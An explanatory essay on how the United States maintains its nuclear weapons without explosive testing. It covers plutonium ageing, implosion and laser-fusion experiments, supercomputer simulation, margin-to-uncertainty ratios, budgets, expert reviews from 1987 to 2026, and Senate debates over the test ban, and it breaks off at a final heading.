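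Many experts had expected the helium to collect into voids, making the metal swell and weaken fairly quickly. Researchers found helium bubbles, which became more numerous with age, but not the swelling. Other properties changed smoothly. In 2006 the two laboratories estimated that most pits in the majority of weapon types would last 85 years or more. Ten years later, however, Reis and colleagues acknowledged that scientists still lacked complete data on how aged plutonium behaves when high explosive drives it inwards, as happens in a weapon.

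### Recreating parts of an explosion

Since nobody may set off the whole sequence, scientists reproduce parts of it separately, the first being the implosion of the pit. The Dual-Axis Radiographic Hydrodynamic Test facility, the X-ray machine that Los Alamos had asked for, photographs full-size implosions from two directions. The second view helps because a dent that is clear from the side may be hard to see from the front. The explosive is real, but a metal that cannot sustain a chain reaction replaces the plutonium. Reis told senators in 1997 that the older X-ray machines could not show the effects of possible defects in an aged pit well enough.

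Subcritical experiments in tunnels at the Nevada test site use real plutonium, but in smaller amounts. The full-size experiments use a different metal, so scientists rely on computer models to combine the two sets of results. The United States has conducted 34 subcritical experiments since 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service, and officials plan to reach three a year by the end of the decade. The experiments also give staff practice in many of the skills they would need to resume full tests.

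Conditions later in the explosion are much harder to reproduce. At Livermore's National Ignition Facility, lasers heat a small container and fill it with X-rays, which crush a capsule of frozen hydrogen about two millimetres across. For an instant the hydrogen reaches temperatures and pressures like those in an exploding weapon. Scientists use the results to check their models of boosting and of the secondary.

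The facility's name refers to "ignition", which Livermore counts as achieved when fusion in the capsule releases more energy than the lasers delivered. This comparison excludes the electricity needed to run the lasers. The best computer codes available when the government planned the facility suggested that ignition was feasible, but Reis and colleagues reported in 2016 that no one had yet achieved it. An experiment did so at the end of 2022, releasing 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser energy, according to heise online's *National Ignition Facility reports new energy record in nuclear fusion*.

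Later shots yielded more, reaching 5.2 megajoules in February 2024 and a record 8.6 megajoules in April 2025, about four times the laser energy (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). The record equals roughly two kilograms of TNT. That is slightly above the four-pound limit the United States once proposed for hydronuclear experiments, although the government reads the treaty as allowing laser fusion of this kind. A 150-kiloton warhead releases about 70 million times as much energy as the record shot.

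Ignition also produces an intense burst of neutrons, which lets researchers test whether weapon parts would survive a nearby nuclear explosion. On 1 October 2025 they used such a burst to irradiate small plutonium samples from an old pit and from a new one made for the W87-1, a warhead now in development. The United States used to do similar work on other weapon parts with underground tests.

Brunton (2026), the director of the National Ignition Facility, reported in *National Ignition Facility Update* that by February 2026 the facility was dealing with growing damage to its laser's optics. The laboratory had temporarily reduced the maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules. In the longer term it plans to raise the maximum to 2.6 megajoules, which could make yields above 30 megajoules possible. In April the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department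 of Energy that looks after the weapons, announced approval of that upgrade (NNSA, 2026).

### Simulating the whole

A simulation combines these parts. It divides a virtual weapon into many small cells and calculates, in tiny time steps, how material and energy move between them. Each part of the calculation has to predict the results of the matching experiments and agree with any relevant data from past nuclear tests.

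Designers of a new weapon could save a great deal of computing if it was symmetrical around its axis, because a two-dimensional calculation of one slice could represent the whole device. Ageing breaks this symmetry. A crack or a patch of corrosion is in one particular place, and the material there may move differently from the material on the opposite side. A remade part that fits slightly unevenly causes the same problem. The computer then has to simulate the whole device in three dimensions.

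Simulating a full volume takes far more arithmetic than simulating a two-dimensional slice. With 1,000 cells along each side, a slice has a million cells and a volume has a billion. Finer detail also adds arithmetic, because halving the width of each cell multiplies the number of cells by four in two dimensions and by eight in three, and usually requires shorter time steps.

Livermore's fusion capsules show how much a small irregularity can affect an implosion. Reis and colleagues describe a plastic membrane that supported the capsule and substantially disturbed its implosion, even though it was only 110 nanometres thick, hundreds of times thinner than a sheet of paper. Better instruments and full three-dimensional simulations helped explain why the early attempts at ignition had failed. Warheads differ from these capsules in more than size, but they also depend on implosions that small defects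 can distort.

No computer in 1993 could do this for a whole weapon in enough detail. That required computers 10,000 times faster, which the laboratories wanted within ten years. The industry then expected speed to double about every 18 months, or increase only about a hundredfold in ten years. The laboratories' goal required speed to double roughly every nine months.

The Department of Energy set up the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, with a ten-year goal of 100 teraflops, or 100 trillion operations a second. The laboratories worked with computer makers on machines that split a problem among thousands of processors, an approach just becoming available, and took turns buying the next and largest one. In October 1997, Reis told the Senate that the initiative had developed the world's fastest supercomputer, by a factor of three. Reis and colleagues write that the programme met its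 milestones and by 2016 had exceeded the ten-year goal by a factor of 200.

The current machine is El Capitan, at Livermore. NNSA signed a $600 million contract for it and expected delivery in late 2022, but it was not dedicated until January 2025 (Axios, *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer*, 2025). In a standard speed test reported by NNSA (2024), it performed 1.742 quintillion operations a second, more than 17,000 times the initiative's original goal. It was the fastest computer in the public rankings until a Chinese machine overtook it in June 2026, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). TOP500 (2026) reported no change in the top ten that November, so El Capitan remains second.

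The laboratories use El Capitan for the old stockpile and for work on two warheads in development, the W87-1 and the W93 (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2024). In a recent demonstration at Livermore, a language model turned a designer's sketch and written request into a working simulation of a fusion capsule and ran thousands of variations.

A faster computer can divide the weapon into smaller cells and include more of the physics. But if scientists have misunderstood how old plutonium responds to a shock, the computer will only calculate the consequences of that mistake in greater detail. This is why Reis insisted in 1997 that simulation would be pointless without experiments to ground it, and that experiments would be of little use unless scientists could interpret them with simulations.

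### Margin and uncertainty

Scientists also need a way to decide whether a simulated result is good enough. The National Academies thought that the likeliest serious failure of the nuclear subsystem was a primary too weak to drive the secondary to full output. For this and other critical points in the explosion, the laboratories compare margin with uncertainty, or how far expected performance exceeds the minimum needed with how wrong that estimate could be:

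ratio = (expected performance − performance needed) ÷ uncertainty

An example in invented units shows how the ratio works.

| Condition of the weapon | Expected | Needed | Uncertainty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first built | 10 | 7 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Aged, with some remade parts | 9 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| After engineers add 1.5 units of performance | 10.5 | 7 | 2 | 1.75 |

The original weapon has a margin of 3, twice the uncertainty, so it should work even if the estimate is off by the full 1.5 units. Ageing lowers the expected performance to 9. It also raises the uncertainty to 2, because the weapon no longer quite matches the one designers tested. The margin is now 2 as well, a ratio of 1, so an error of the full 2 units would bring performance down to 7, the minimum the weapon needs to work.

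Engineers can improve the ratio by raising performance. In a real primary, they can do this by changing the mix of boost gas, replacing the gas more often, or storing and delivering it better. The National Academies urged the laboratories to make such changes where appropriate, because earlier nuclear tests had shown that they worked. In the example, an extra 1.5 units of performance brings the ratio back to 1.75. The weapon is now expected to perform better than when it was new, but the ratio remains below 2 because the uncertainty is also higher.

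Scientists could also reach a ratio of 1.75 without changing the aged weapon, by reducing the uncertainty from 2 to about 1.14. That could take years of experiments, whereas adding fresh boost gas is comparatively simple. But improving the weapon's performance does not show whether scientists have estimated the uncertainty correctly.

That estimate is the method's weak point because it depends partly on expert judgement and can leave out an effect that nobody has thought of. The minimum needed may be doubtful too. The National Academies found that in many cases scientists knew the lowest adequate primary yield only from calculations "of uncertain validity". A ratio of 2 therefore does not correspond to a known probability that the weapon will work.

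Definitions of margin also differ. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, measured margin from the minimum expected yield instead of the best estimate. If all the uncertainty in the first row of the table concerns the weapon's own performance, the minimum expected yield is 8.5 and the margin is 1.5 instead of 3. Dividing by the same uncertainty would then give a ratio of 1, compared with 2 under the other definition. A ratio therefore means little unless the person quoting it explains how they measured the margin.

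### Repairs and the yearly judgement

When a defect matters, the preferred remedy is to remake the part exactly as it was. This can be difficult because, for instance, manufacturers stop selling particular adhesives and safety rules change how workers may handle a material. The National Academies thought some differences were inevitable and advised keeping them within the range covered by past tests.

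Engineers replace some parts on a fixed schedule and regularly top up the tritium. The United States stopped making tritium in 1988, and in 1997 it was using the surplus from retired weapons. It now makes tritium in two power reactors run by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity company.

Larger refurbishments, which officials call life extension programmes, are meant to keep a warhead in service for another 20 to 30 years. The United States is also rebuilding its ability to make pits, and aims to produce 80 a year as close to 2030 as possible. Those pits will reduce reliance on old plutonium, but the laboratories will have to show that pits from a new production line perform like the ones in past tests.

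All this evidence goes into the annual assessment, which Congress wrote into law in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2003. The results go through the secretaries of energy and defence to the president and Congress. By 2015 the government had completed 19 assessments, according to the Department of Energy. If an urgent problem seemed to require a nuclear test, officials would notify the president and Congress without waiting for the next report.

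### What it costs

Reis and colleagues recall that the original planners expected stewardship to cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years, about as much as the testing programme. When Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in 1997, his administration committed about $4.5 billion for fiscal year 1999, not counting construction of a new source of tritium. The money paid for the large scientific machines that the laboratories had bargained for, but around half the programme went on making replacement parts and modernising factories.

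Spending is now much higher. Congress provided $20.4 billion for nuclear weapons work in fiscal year 2026, and the administration requested $27.4 billion for 2027. The table's figures come from the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification* and exclude another $3.9 billion that Congress provided in a separate law in 2025.

| Programme | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested |
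|---|---|---|
| Simulation and computing | $866 million | $910 million |
| Laser and other fusion experiments, including the Livermore upgrade | $829 million | $914 million |
| Assessment science, including work on the Nevada underground complex | $976 million | $1,504 million |
| All research, technology and engineering | $3,310 million | $4,567 million |
| All weapons activities | $20,378 million | $27,441 million |

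The totals are a poor measure of what it costs to do without tests. They are not adjusted for inflation, and they include security, new factories and seven programmes running at once to modernise warheads. Research, technology and engineering were only about 16 per cent of the 2026 budget, and even some of that supports new weapons. The United States would also need many of the same factories and repairs if it were still testing.

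The 2027 figures may change. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee proposed $22.1 billion for weapons activities, $5.4 billion less than the request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

### How far the method depends on old explosions

Weapon designers already used simulation before the test ban. During the Cold War, they could not test a weapon under every condition it might meet, such as each possible age of its boost gas, so they tested a few cases and used computers to estimate the rest. Stewardship relies on the same approach, with much better computers but no new tests.

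The United States counts 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992. The National Academies considered those from the last 25 years or so of testing the most useful, because many involved designs related to the current stockpile and the instruments were better. When scientists improve a code, they can use it to simulate one of these old tests and compare its results with the test data. If the two disagree, either the code is wrong or someone has misread the data. If they agree, the code becomes more credible, though more so for similar weapons than for very different ones.

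The long wait for ignition shows what can happen without such a record. Livermore's codes suggested that the laser could ignite a capsule, but no one had yet done this in a laboratory, and the capsules proved far more sensitive to imperfections than scientists had expected. The scientists could keep trying and correct their models after each failure, but a test ban would prevent them from doing this with a new kind of warhead.

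The National Academies did not expect stewardship to let the laboratories certify new nuclear designs with the confidence they had in existing ones. The laboratories could accept much lower confidence, or return to simpler designs such as a gun-type weapon, which fires one piece of nuclear material into another. They could also put an already tested nuclear subsystem into a new bomb or missile. The Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts worry that current work on new warheads could lead to demands for more tests.

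The archive also contains little evidence about weapons that are 40 or 60 years old, which is the evidence stewardship most needs. Almost all the stockpile weapons that the United States exploded were new, so the records mainly show how a sound weapon behaves. Scientists have to start from those results and use experiments on aged materials to work out what has changed. Each remade part also makes a weapon differ a little more from the version that designers tested.

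Simulation thus extends a country's archive of past tests but can't replace it. A country that had conducted few tests could buy a computer as fast as El Capitan, but it would have far less evidence to check the results against.

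## What expert reviews found about keeping weapons without tests

In October 1987 three managers at Livermore told Congress that US nuclear weapons would not stay reliable for long without test explosions. Ray Kidder, a physicist at the same laboratory, reported that they would. The main outside reviews since then have mostly agreed with Kidder, but always on the condition that the government keeps paying for inspection, repairs and skilled people.

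### Two answers from Livermore

Six members of Congress had asked for Kidder by name. They wanted to know whether past faults in warheads showed that nuclear tests were necessary, or whether inspection, non-nuclear testing and rebuilding would be enough. Livermore's director let Kidder do the study and promised him the relevant materials, but also had George Miller, who ran the laboratory's defence work, prepare a separate report.

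Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability*, reported that a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems. In three quarters of those cases, testing had also revealed the problem. They acknowledged that engineers had fixed most stockpile problems without a test, but thought this was possible only because those engineers had years of test experience. Without tests, they wrote, that expertise might fade in as little as three to five years, as it had during the testing moratorium from 1958 to 1961.

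Their strongest evidence concerned two recent warheads, the W68 for Poseidon submarine missiles and the W84 for a ground-launched cruise missile. In tests, both had yielded less than experienced designers predicted from the production specifications, and the laboratory still could not fully explain why. The W68 was a rebuilt weapon, so its poor result also raised doubt that a factory could simply make old warheads again.

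Kidder (1987), in *Maintaining the US Stockpile of Nuclear Weapons*, reviewed the 14 designs that supporters of testing usually cited. He concluded that these cases had little if any relevance to the weapons of 1987, which were robust enough for the country to trust rebuilt copies without nuclear tests. He also urged the Energy Department to start a programme to prepare for maintaining the stockpile without such tests.

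Much of the disagreement was about what counts as adequate testing. If the faulty designs had entered service after too few tests, their problems were weak evidence about well-tested weapons. Miller and colleagues replied that no weapon is ever thoroughly tested, and that each of the faulty ones had seemed adequately tested at the time. In 2002 the National Academies largely agreed with Kidder, finding that almost all the cited problems either could be corrected without a test or came from too little testing during development.

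Miller and colleagues also wanted tests for other purposes, including developing warheads for new missiles and researching future weapons. By 1995 the government no longer planned new designs, and this change in plans, rather than any advance in science, removed some of the case for testing. Their report also recommended supplementing test data with better computers, more equipment for studying implosions and a fusion laboratory if Congress restricted testing further. Livermore therefore wanted several of stewardship's main tools years before anyone proposed them as a replacement for tests.

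### JASON's report of August 1995

The review closest to Clinton's decision came from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government. It is dated 3 August 1995, eight days before he announced the zero-yield policy, and is probably the outside report that Cornwell thought had decided the matter. Sidney Drell, who in 1993 had favoured some tests for political reasons, chaired the study. Its 14 authors also included the physicists Freeman Dyson and Richard Garwin and the Livermore weapon designer Seymour Sack. They examined the evidence on each type of weapon the country planned to keep, and wrote a classified report with a public summary.

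Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995), in *Nuclear Testing*, found that the United States could have high confidence in these weapons. They based this on 50 years of experience and more than 1,000 tests, including about 150 tests of modern weapon types in the previous 20 years. They then considered how much tests of different sizes would add to that confidence.

| Size of test | What it could show | View of Drell and colleagues |
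|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 pounds | Whether the weapon is safe if its explosive goes off accidentally at one point | No present or expected need |
| Up to 100 tons | How fission proceeds before boosting | Partial and possibly misleading |
| About 500 tons | Whether boosting starts properly | Useful for the stockpile only if testing continues indefinitely |
| Above about 10,000 tons | Whether a repaired primary reaches full yield and ignites the secondary | Possibly necessary after a very serious fault |

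The 500-ton limit mattered most because the Pentagon had asked for it. A test of that size lets scientists estimate the full yield of an identical primary. But if a factory rebuilt the primary in 2020 with a new adhesive and slightly different machining, a 1998 test of the original could not show that the new version worked, though it would have taught scientists more about boosting in general. Scientists would have to test the 2020 version, and later ones too. Drell and colleagues pointed out that a treaty allowing this would only limit the size of tests.

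Drell and colleagues gave 500-ton tests a lower priority than inspecting and remanufacturing weapons or widening their performance margins. Every weapon type had an adequate margin, and the laboratories could increase it by straightforward means. If a fault was too serious for these measures to fix, a 500-ton test might not be enough to certify the repair. The United States would then have to withdraw from the treaty and conduct larger tests. They concluded that their findings were consistent with joining a permanent ban, as long as it had the usual withdrawal clause.

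Supercomputers had only a small part in this reasoning. The authors mentioned computing mainly as a way to learn more from old test data, and listed the weaker computers of earlier decades as one cause of past design mistakes. Their confidence in 1995, before the laboratories had the new machines, came from adequate margins and past tests, and their plan for preserving it relied on inspectors, factories and experienced staff. So it is misleading to say that simulation alone made the ban technically acceptable. But they endorsed the stewardship programme as a whole, and a JASON study the year before had supported most of its proposed facilities.

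The activist Greg Mello sharply criticized that earlier study in *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers* (1995). He questioned the group's independence because many of its members had worked for institutions that the Energy Department funded. Drell's institution, the Stanford Linear Accelerator, received about $180 million a year from the department. Mello also complained that the department had not asked JASON which facilities were necessary or whether they were worth the cost.

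These are good reasons to discount JASON's support for expensive machines. They are weaker reasons to doubt its finding on small tests, which contradicted the Pentagon's request and the view of most people at the Omaha meeting. But that finding suited O'Leary, who had already opposed such tests.

### The National Academies in 2002 and 2012

After the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, General Shalikashvili, who was by then advising the government on it, asked the National Academies to examine the technical objections. The panel included three former directors of the weapons laboratories, according to the Arms Control Association's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*. The panel published its report in July 2002, with further analysis in a classified annex.

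The National Academies panel judged that the United States could maintain confidence in its existing weapons without tests if the government funded the work adequately and focused it on the right tasks. It thought this confidence had a better technical basis in 2002 than when testing stopped ten years earlier. But it warned against making confidence appear to depend on whether the laboratories' large new machines met their goals, and against letting spending on those machines crowd out the ability to rebuild weapons. The panel's three former laboratory directors might have been expected to be more enthusiastic about facilities the laboratories had bargained for, so their caution adds some weight to this advice.

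*The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (National Research Council, 2012), written by a second committee, updated the 2002 panel's work. It found that the laboratories' abilities had grown more than that panel expected. The laboratories had found and fixed significant problems, and had refurbished warheads satisfactorily without tests. The committee also gave computing more prominence than Drell and colleagues had, listing it among the essentials for maintaining a stockpile without tests. This makes sense, because simulation becomes more useful as weapons age and the people who tested them retire.

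The committee mostly complained about neglect. Inspectors had not recently been collecting the amount and kinds of data that future assessments would need, and some factories were 50 years old. The committee noticed that Clinton's Safeguards did not mention the ability to produce weapons, and that Congress had no way to check whether the government was fulfilling them. The treaty would be permanent, but the work that made it acceptable depended on annual budgets, and the committee warned that letting capabilities decay for lack of resources has the same consequences as deciding to give them up.

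### How long plutonium lasts

The lifetime of plutonium pits affects how soon the United States must rely on new ones that it cannot test in an explosion. A pit's life ends when ageing has reduced the weapon's margin by an unacceptable amount, so lifetimes vary by weapon type.

The government had earlier estimated that pits would last at least 45 to 60 years, according to a summary from the American Physical Society. In 2006 the laboratories raised that minimum to 85 years or more for most pits. Between 2004 and 2006, JASON received briefings and examined how the laboratories used old test data and statistics. It saw most, but not all, of their lifetime estimates. It concluded that most pit types had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years. Scientific American's *An Unanswered Question at the Heart of the U.S.’s Nuclear Arsenal* recounts that the others could reach the same age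 after straightforward adjustments.

JASON was more cautious in 2019. A Senate committee had asked for an update, but the question was too broad to answer in one summer, so JASON first wrote a short letter. It urged the government to restart pit manufacturing "as expeditiously as possible" (quoted in the Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing*, 2020), but acknowledged that current assessments of ageing did "not indicate any impending issues for the stockpile".

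The public version did not explain how these statements fitted together. Stephen Young of the Union of Concerned Scientists complained that, unlike the earlier study, it contained no data (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, *NNSA Moves to Expand Plutonium Pit Production*, 2020). Officials nevertheless used the letter to help justify their production plans (Liang, *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'*, 2026). Critics writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) thought current pits had at least 60 years left. That is roughly what the 2006 finding implies, since a pit made in 1985 would be 100 years old in 2085.

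JASON completed the newest assessment, *Plutonium Aging* (2026), in March. NNSA released a short summary in August and withheld the rest. Before 2010, experiments on plutonium as old as the stockpile's had shown no loss of any property that mattered to performance, partly because some of the radiation damage to the metal repairs itself. Researchers have since found some effects of age in both naturally and artificially aged samples. JASON judged that the plutonium was ageing slowly and that the changes gave no reason to doubt current performance.

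The summary gives no new lifetime in years. The laboratories are due to update their assessments for each weapon by fiscal year 2030, but construction delays have held up an underground facility for subcritical experiments that would help. JASON also advised caution about statistical studies of old data collected for other purposes, and wanted outside experts to review the studies before officials relied on them. This further limits what scientists can learn from the archive of past tests.

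JASON reported changes in the ageing plutonium and advised NNSA to establish pit production in case it needed to respond to them. Spaulding and Asplund (2026) overstate this finding in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* when they argue that NNSA is cutting safety corners to fix a problem that leading scientists say does not exist. But the slow ageing does weaken the case for producing pits quickly. Liang reports that officials were confident earlier in 2026 that Los Alamos could speed up production to make 100 pits by 2028.

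### Does confidence have to decay?

Miller and colleagues gave the classic argument that keeping weapons reliable requires nuclear tests. No factory can copy an old weapon exactly, partly because written specifications never include everything the original workers knew, so each rebuilt weapon contains small, untested changes. Meanwhile, the designers with test experience retire. Eventually people who have never conducted a test must judge weapons that others designed decades earlier, which Miller and colleagues called "a script for failure". The Senate still included their 1987 report in the record of a 1997 hearing, *Senate Hearing 105-267*.

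In 2002, a National Academies panel addressed the concerns that small changes to weapons would accumulate and that new designers would lack test experience. It found that weapons had varied slightly even in their original production runs, and that those in the stockpile were not very sensitive to small differences. Wider performance margins could compensate for such differences, and the laboratories could stop them from accumulating by documenting every change and avoiding unnecessary ones. New designers could learn from old test data, experiments and improved computer codes. The panel thought that the lack of new weapons to design hurt recruitment more than the lack of tests did. It saw no reason why the tools for understanding weapons could not improve at least as fast as the weapons aged.

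Experience since then partly supports the panel. Miller and colleagues feared that U.S. expertise might fade within three to five years without tests, but the country has now gone 34 years without one, and the 2012 committee found that the laboratories had become better at studying their weapons. Nobody has checked the laboratories' conclusions against a full explosion, however, so their confidence is only indirect evidence that the weapons would work. The 2002 panel admitted that scientists could not reliably calculate the effects of small manufacturing variations. Drell and colleagues also thought accumulated changes might eventually reduce confidence, and Hecker had refused to promise Shalikashvili that the weapons would stay reliable.

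New pits make the objection harder to answer. The panel was somewhat reassured that past failures had all appeared within three years of a weapon entering the stockpile, because the existing weapons were much older than that. A warhead with newly made pits will go through those early years again, this time without nuclear tests that could reveal a low yield like the W84's. Wide margins would help, but the laboratories must understand the new parts well enough to know how wide the margins need to be.

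### Is the programme too capable?

Opponents of nuclear weapons worried instead that stewardship would let the laboratories keep designing weapons under a treaty that was supposed to stop them. India made the same complaint.

Mello found support for this in government documents. In September 1994 the Pentagon told the Energy Department to maintain the ability to "design, fabricate, and certify new warheads". In a study that year, JASON described stewardship as compensation for the loss of underground tests, but said the United States must not appear to be compensating by improving its ability to design advanced weapons. Mello thought these aims contradicted each other and could be reconciled only by deceiving other countries.

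The nuclear powers promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race. Activists from the Western States Legal Foundation, working with Greenpeace, argued in *Laboratory Testing in a Test Ban/Non-Proliferation Regime* (Veiluva, Burroughs and colleagues, 1995) that building advanced laboratories to continue weapons research was inconsistent with that promise. The test ban itself does not prohibit such laboratories, so their legal argument rests on the earlier treaty's requirements and on the purpose of a ban.

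Christopher Paine and Matthew McKinzie of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, described the programme's goal as "virtual testing" in *Does the U.S. Science-Based Stockpile Stewardship Program Pose a Proliferation Threat?*, the long version of a 1998 article. They quoted John Hopson, who managed weapons computing at Los Alamos, as saying that simulating old weapons to assess them would probably be harder than simulating new ones to design them. If so, computers good enough for maintenance would also be good enough for design.

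They also feared that the laboratories would spread dangerous knowledge. Without tests to settle technical arguments, weapons scientists wanted outside researchers to check more of their work, so they published papers, spoke at conferences and formed partnerships with universities. At a plasma physics meeting in 1997, weapons laboratories from several countries took part in 60 per cent of the invited talks on the kind of fusion studied at the National Ignition Facility. Such talks can help other countries understand how thermonuclear weapons work, though understanding the physics is far from enough to produce a usable weapon.

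Hopson's comparison shows that stewardship helps preserve design skills, but that simulating a new weapon is easier than trusting the result without past tests of similar designs. The Arms Control Association's *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing* similarly argues that under a ban, a nuclear power might design and build new weapons within its existing experience, though it would not fully trust them, but could not develop radically new kinds, such as an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. When testing was allowed, the United States typically used about six tests to develop each new model.

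Some critics thought the programme was far larger than maintaining the weapons required. In a 1997 article in *Nature*, Ray Kidder found serious flaws in the government's plans and preferred to remanufacture proven weapons when necessary. *The Stockpile Stewardship Charade*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, called the programme a "political payoff" to end the laboratories' resistance to a ban. That accusation fits the evidence of bargaining in 1993, but it does not show that the research was useless.

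Even JASON had doubts about the balance. In a January 1998 study quoted by Paine and McKinzie, it listed the most urgent tasks for the next five to ten years, including studying aged explosives and plutonium and inspecting secondaries. It found that the laboratories' plans lacked the focus and coordination to carry them out.

The two opposing criticisms share a concern that untested changes could make weapons less reliable. In 1997 the Los Alamos Study Group argued that stewardship itself could do this by producing untested designs. With powerful tools, designers might be tempted to make changes that leave everyone less sure the weapons would work. Drell and colleagues had also seen this danger and called for "self-discipline" to avoid modifications that might compromise reliability, even those intended as improvements.

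### Maintenance and improvement

Stewardship improves weapons as well as preserving them. Engineers can modernise most parts outside the nuclear subsystem, including those that prevent accidental or unauthorised use. The 2002 panel wanted rebuilt nuclear parts to stay as close as possible to the originals, but by 2012 the National Research Council thought the laboratories had learned enough to consider reusing or replacing nuclear components to make warheads safer and more secure. The laboratories are now developing two warheads, so the critics were right that design work would continue.

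Past tests still limit that work, but the United States has conducted more than 1,000, so the limits are wide. The 2012 committee thought the country could recreate any type of weapon it had tested before, including types it no longer kept. In its view, the most plausible technical reason to resume testing would be that a rival's activities led the United States to want a weapon unlike any it had tested.

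## Senate votes and the debate over resuming tests

On 4 August 1995, a week before Clinton announced the zero-yield policy, the Senate voted 56 to 44 to keep $50 million in a defence bill for preparing hydronuclear experiments. Senators who spoke in favour of the experiments also supported stockpile stewardship, but they did not trust it to work without any nuclear tests. That doubt helped defeat the test ban treaty four years later.

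### The money for small tests

The Armed Services Committee added the $50 million, which the administration had not requested. James Exon, who had co-written the 1992 moratorium, proposed an amendment to remove the money. The 56 senators voted to set his amendment aside. The president would still have had to approve any experiment, so the senators were not voting to carry out tests. During the debate, Mark Hatfield promised to use his position as chairman of the Appropriations Committee to block the money (Congressional Record, 1995).

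The same day, the Senate approved by voice vote a wider amendment that added $239 million for stewardship. The programme thus had broad support, and senators were mostly arguing over what belonged in it. Dirk Kempthorne, an Idaho Republican, read from a Los Alamos document that Hecker had given the committee. It described the laboratory's plan to gather hydronuclear data on every type of weapon in the stockpile. Kempthorne concluded that hydronuclear tests were an important part of stewardship.

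Kempthorne also worried about timing, because he expected the programme to take ten years to set up and perhaps another ten to prove accurate, about as long as designers had meant the weapons to last. Richard Bryan, a Nevada Democrat, said the laboratories would still need certain tests with nuclear material even when all the new machines were running.

Opponents of the money thought the diplomatic harm would outweigh any technical benefit. Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, reminded the Senate that the United States had just secured the extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty by promising a comprehensive ban. John Glenn of Ohio pointed to a double standard. Under a 1994 law, the United States imposed sanctions on any country without nuclear weapons that set off a device with a nuclear yield of one pound, but the four-pound limit would allow the United States four times that yield.

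Both sides cited a new JASON report, dated the day before the vote. Harry Reid of Nevada and Jon Kyl of Arizona quoted a sentence that called certain experiments useful, and mistook it for support for hydronuclear tests. O'Leary, upset by this, telephoned Exon, who put the report's summary into the record. Levin explained that the sentence was about experiments that never reach a self-sustaining chain reaction. JASON had found no persuasive case for using hydronuclear tests to detect small changes in how weapons perform.

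The vote mostly followed party lines. Of the 54 Republicans, 49 voted to keep the money, while 39 of the 46 Democrats voted to remove it. The seven Democrats who voted to keep it included Reid and Bryan, whose state contained the test site. Reid denied that this was his motive and said most of the money would go to laboratories in other states.

In *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Spring (1995) treated the vote as a forecast of the Senate's vote on a test ban treaty. The treaty would need 67 votes if every senator voted, so Spring reasoned that Clinton was 23 short. But a senator could want four-pound experiments and still favour a test ban, since the US position in the treaty negotiations at the time allowed them. Reid said he supported a ban and offered to write the four-pound limit into the bill. Five of the seven Democrats who voted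 for the money were still in the Senate in 1999, and all five voted for the treaty.

Some of Spring's other predictions have been less accurate. He wrote that the United States would never replace its Minuteman III missile without further tests, but it is now developing a successor and has not resumed testing.

### Kyl's questions and Schlesinger's argument

Kyl returned to the subject in a June 1996 debate, also printed in the Congressional Record. The 1992 law would forbid safety and reliability tests after September 1996, and he wanted to let the president conduct them after that date until a treaty took effect. The administration replied that stewardship made such tests unnecessary. Kyl answered that, if so, the administration ought to fund the programme properly. Bruce Tarter, the director of Livermore, had called $4 billion a year the minimum, and the administration had requested $3.7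 billion. O'Leary had told a Senate subcommittee that there was reason to be concerned about funding in later years. Kyl's proposal never became law.

In September 1997, the month Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate, Hecker and Tarter answered Kyl's written questions about it. Their letters are in the record of an October hearing, the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Safety and Reliability of the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (1997). Thad Cochran, the Mississippi Republican who chaired the hearing, quoted Hecker as saying that there was no substitute for testing a complete weapon and that a robust programme of tests "would certainly increase our confidence". The directors had nevertheless pledged their best efforts to make stewardship work.

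Cochran's staff had also talked to senior officials at the laboratories and the Energy Department. He said nearly all of them would have preferred to delay joining the treaty until the programme was more mature. One told the staff that they did not know whether stewardship was good enough, or when they would know. Cochran was building a case and did not name these officials, but their doubts resemble those Hecker says he expressed to General Shalikashvili in 1995.

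James Schlesinger, a former secretary of defence and energy, used these doubts to argue against the treaty. He told the hearing that confidence in the weapons would inevitably decline as they aged and as engineers replaced old parts with slightly different ones. Stewardship would slow the decline, but nobody yet knew by how much. The new machines would take about a decade to build, and scientists would need more years to run the experiments and interpret them. The Senate would therefore be accepting a permanent ban long before it could judge the replacement for testing. Schlesinger also feared that once the treaty was ratified, presidents and Congress would lose interest in paying for the programme.

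Schlesinger thought the government had asked the laboratories the wrong question. It had asked how they could best preserve confidence if an agreement ruled out tests, but never what they would do to preserve as much confidence as possible. He said the answer to the second question was still periodic tests of one or two kilotons.

Levin had defended the programme in his opening statement, before Schlesinger testified. He acknowledged that, like most things in life, it came with no guarantees. He focused on whether the safeguards, including the ability to resume testing, made it reasonable to rely on the programme. He also said stewardship had "enabled the President to decide to seek a zero-yield test ban treaty". This supports the view that stewardship made the ban acceptable to the administration, although Levin was defending the treaty and had reason to stress the programme's importance.

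Schlesinger's argument about permanence has held up better than his technical forecasts. He said even much more powerful computers could not simulate a weapon in three dimensions, but the laboratories' computers now can. Outside reviewers found in 2002 and 2012 that technical understanding of the weapons had improved since testing stopped. Senators could not have known this in 1997, however, and the 2012 reviewers shared Schlesinger's concern about money.

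### The treaty's defeat

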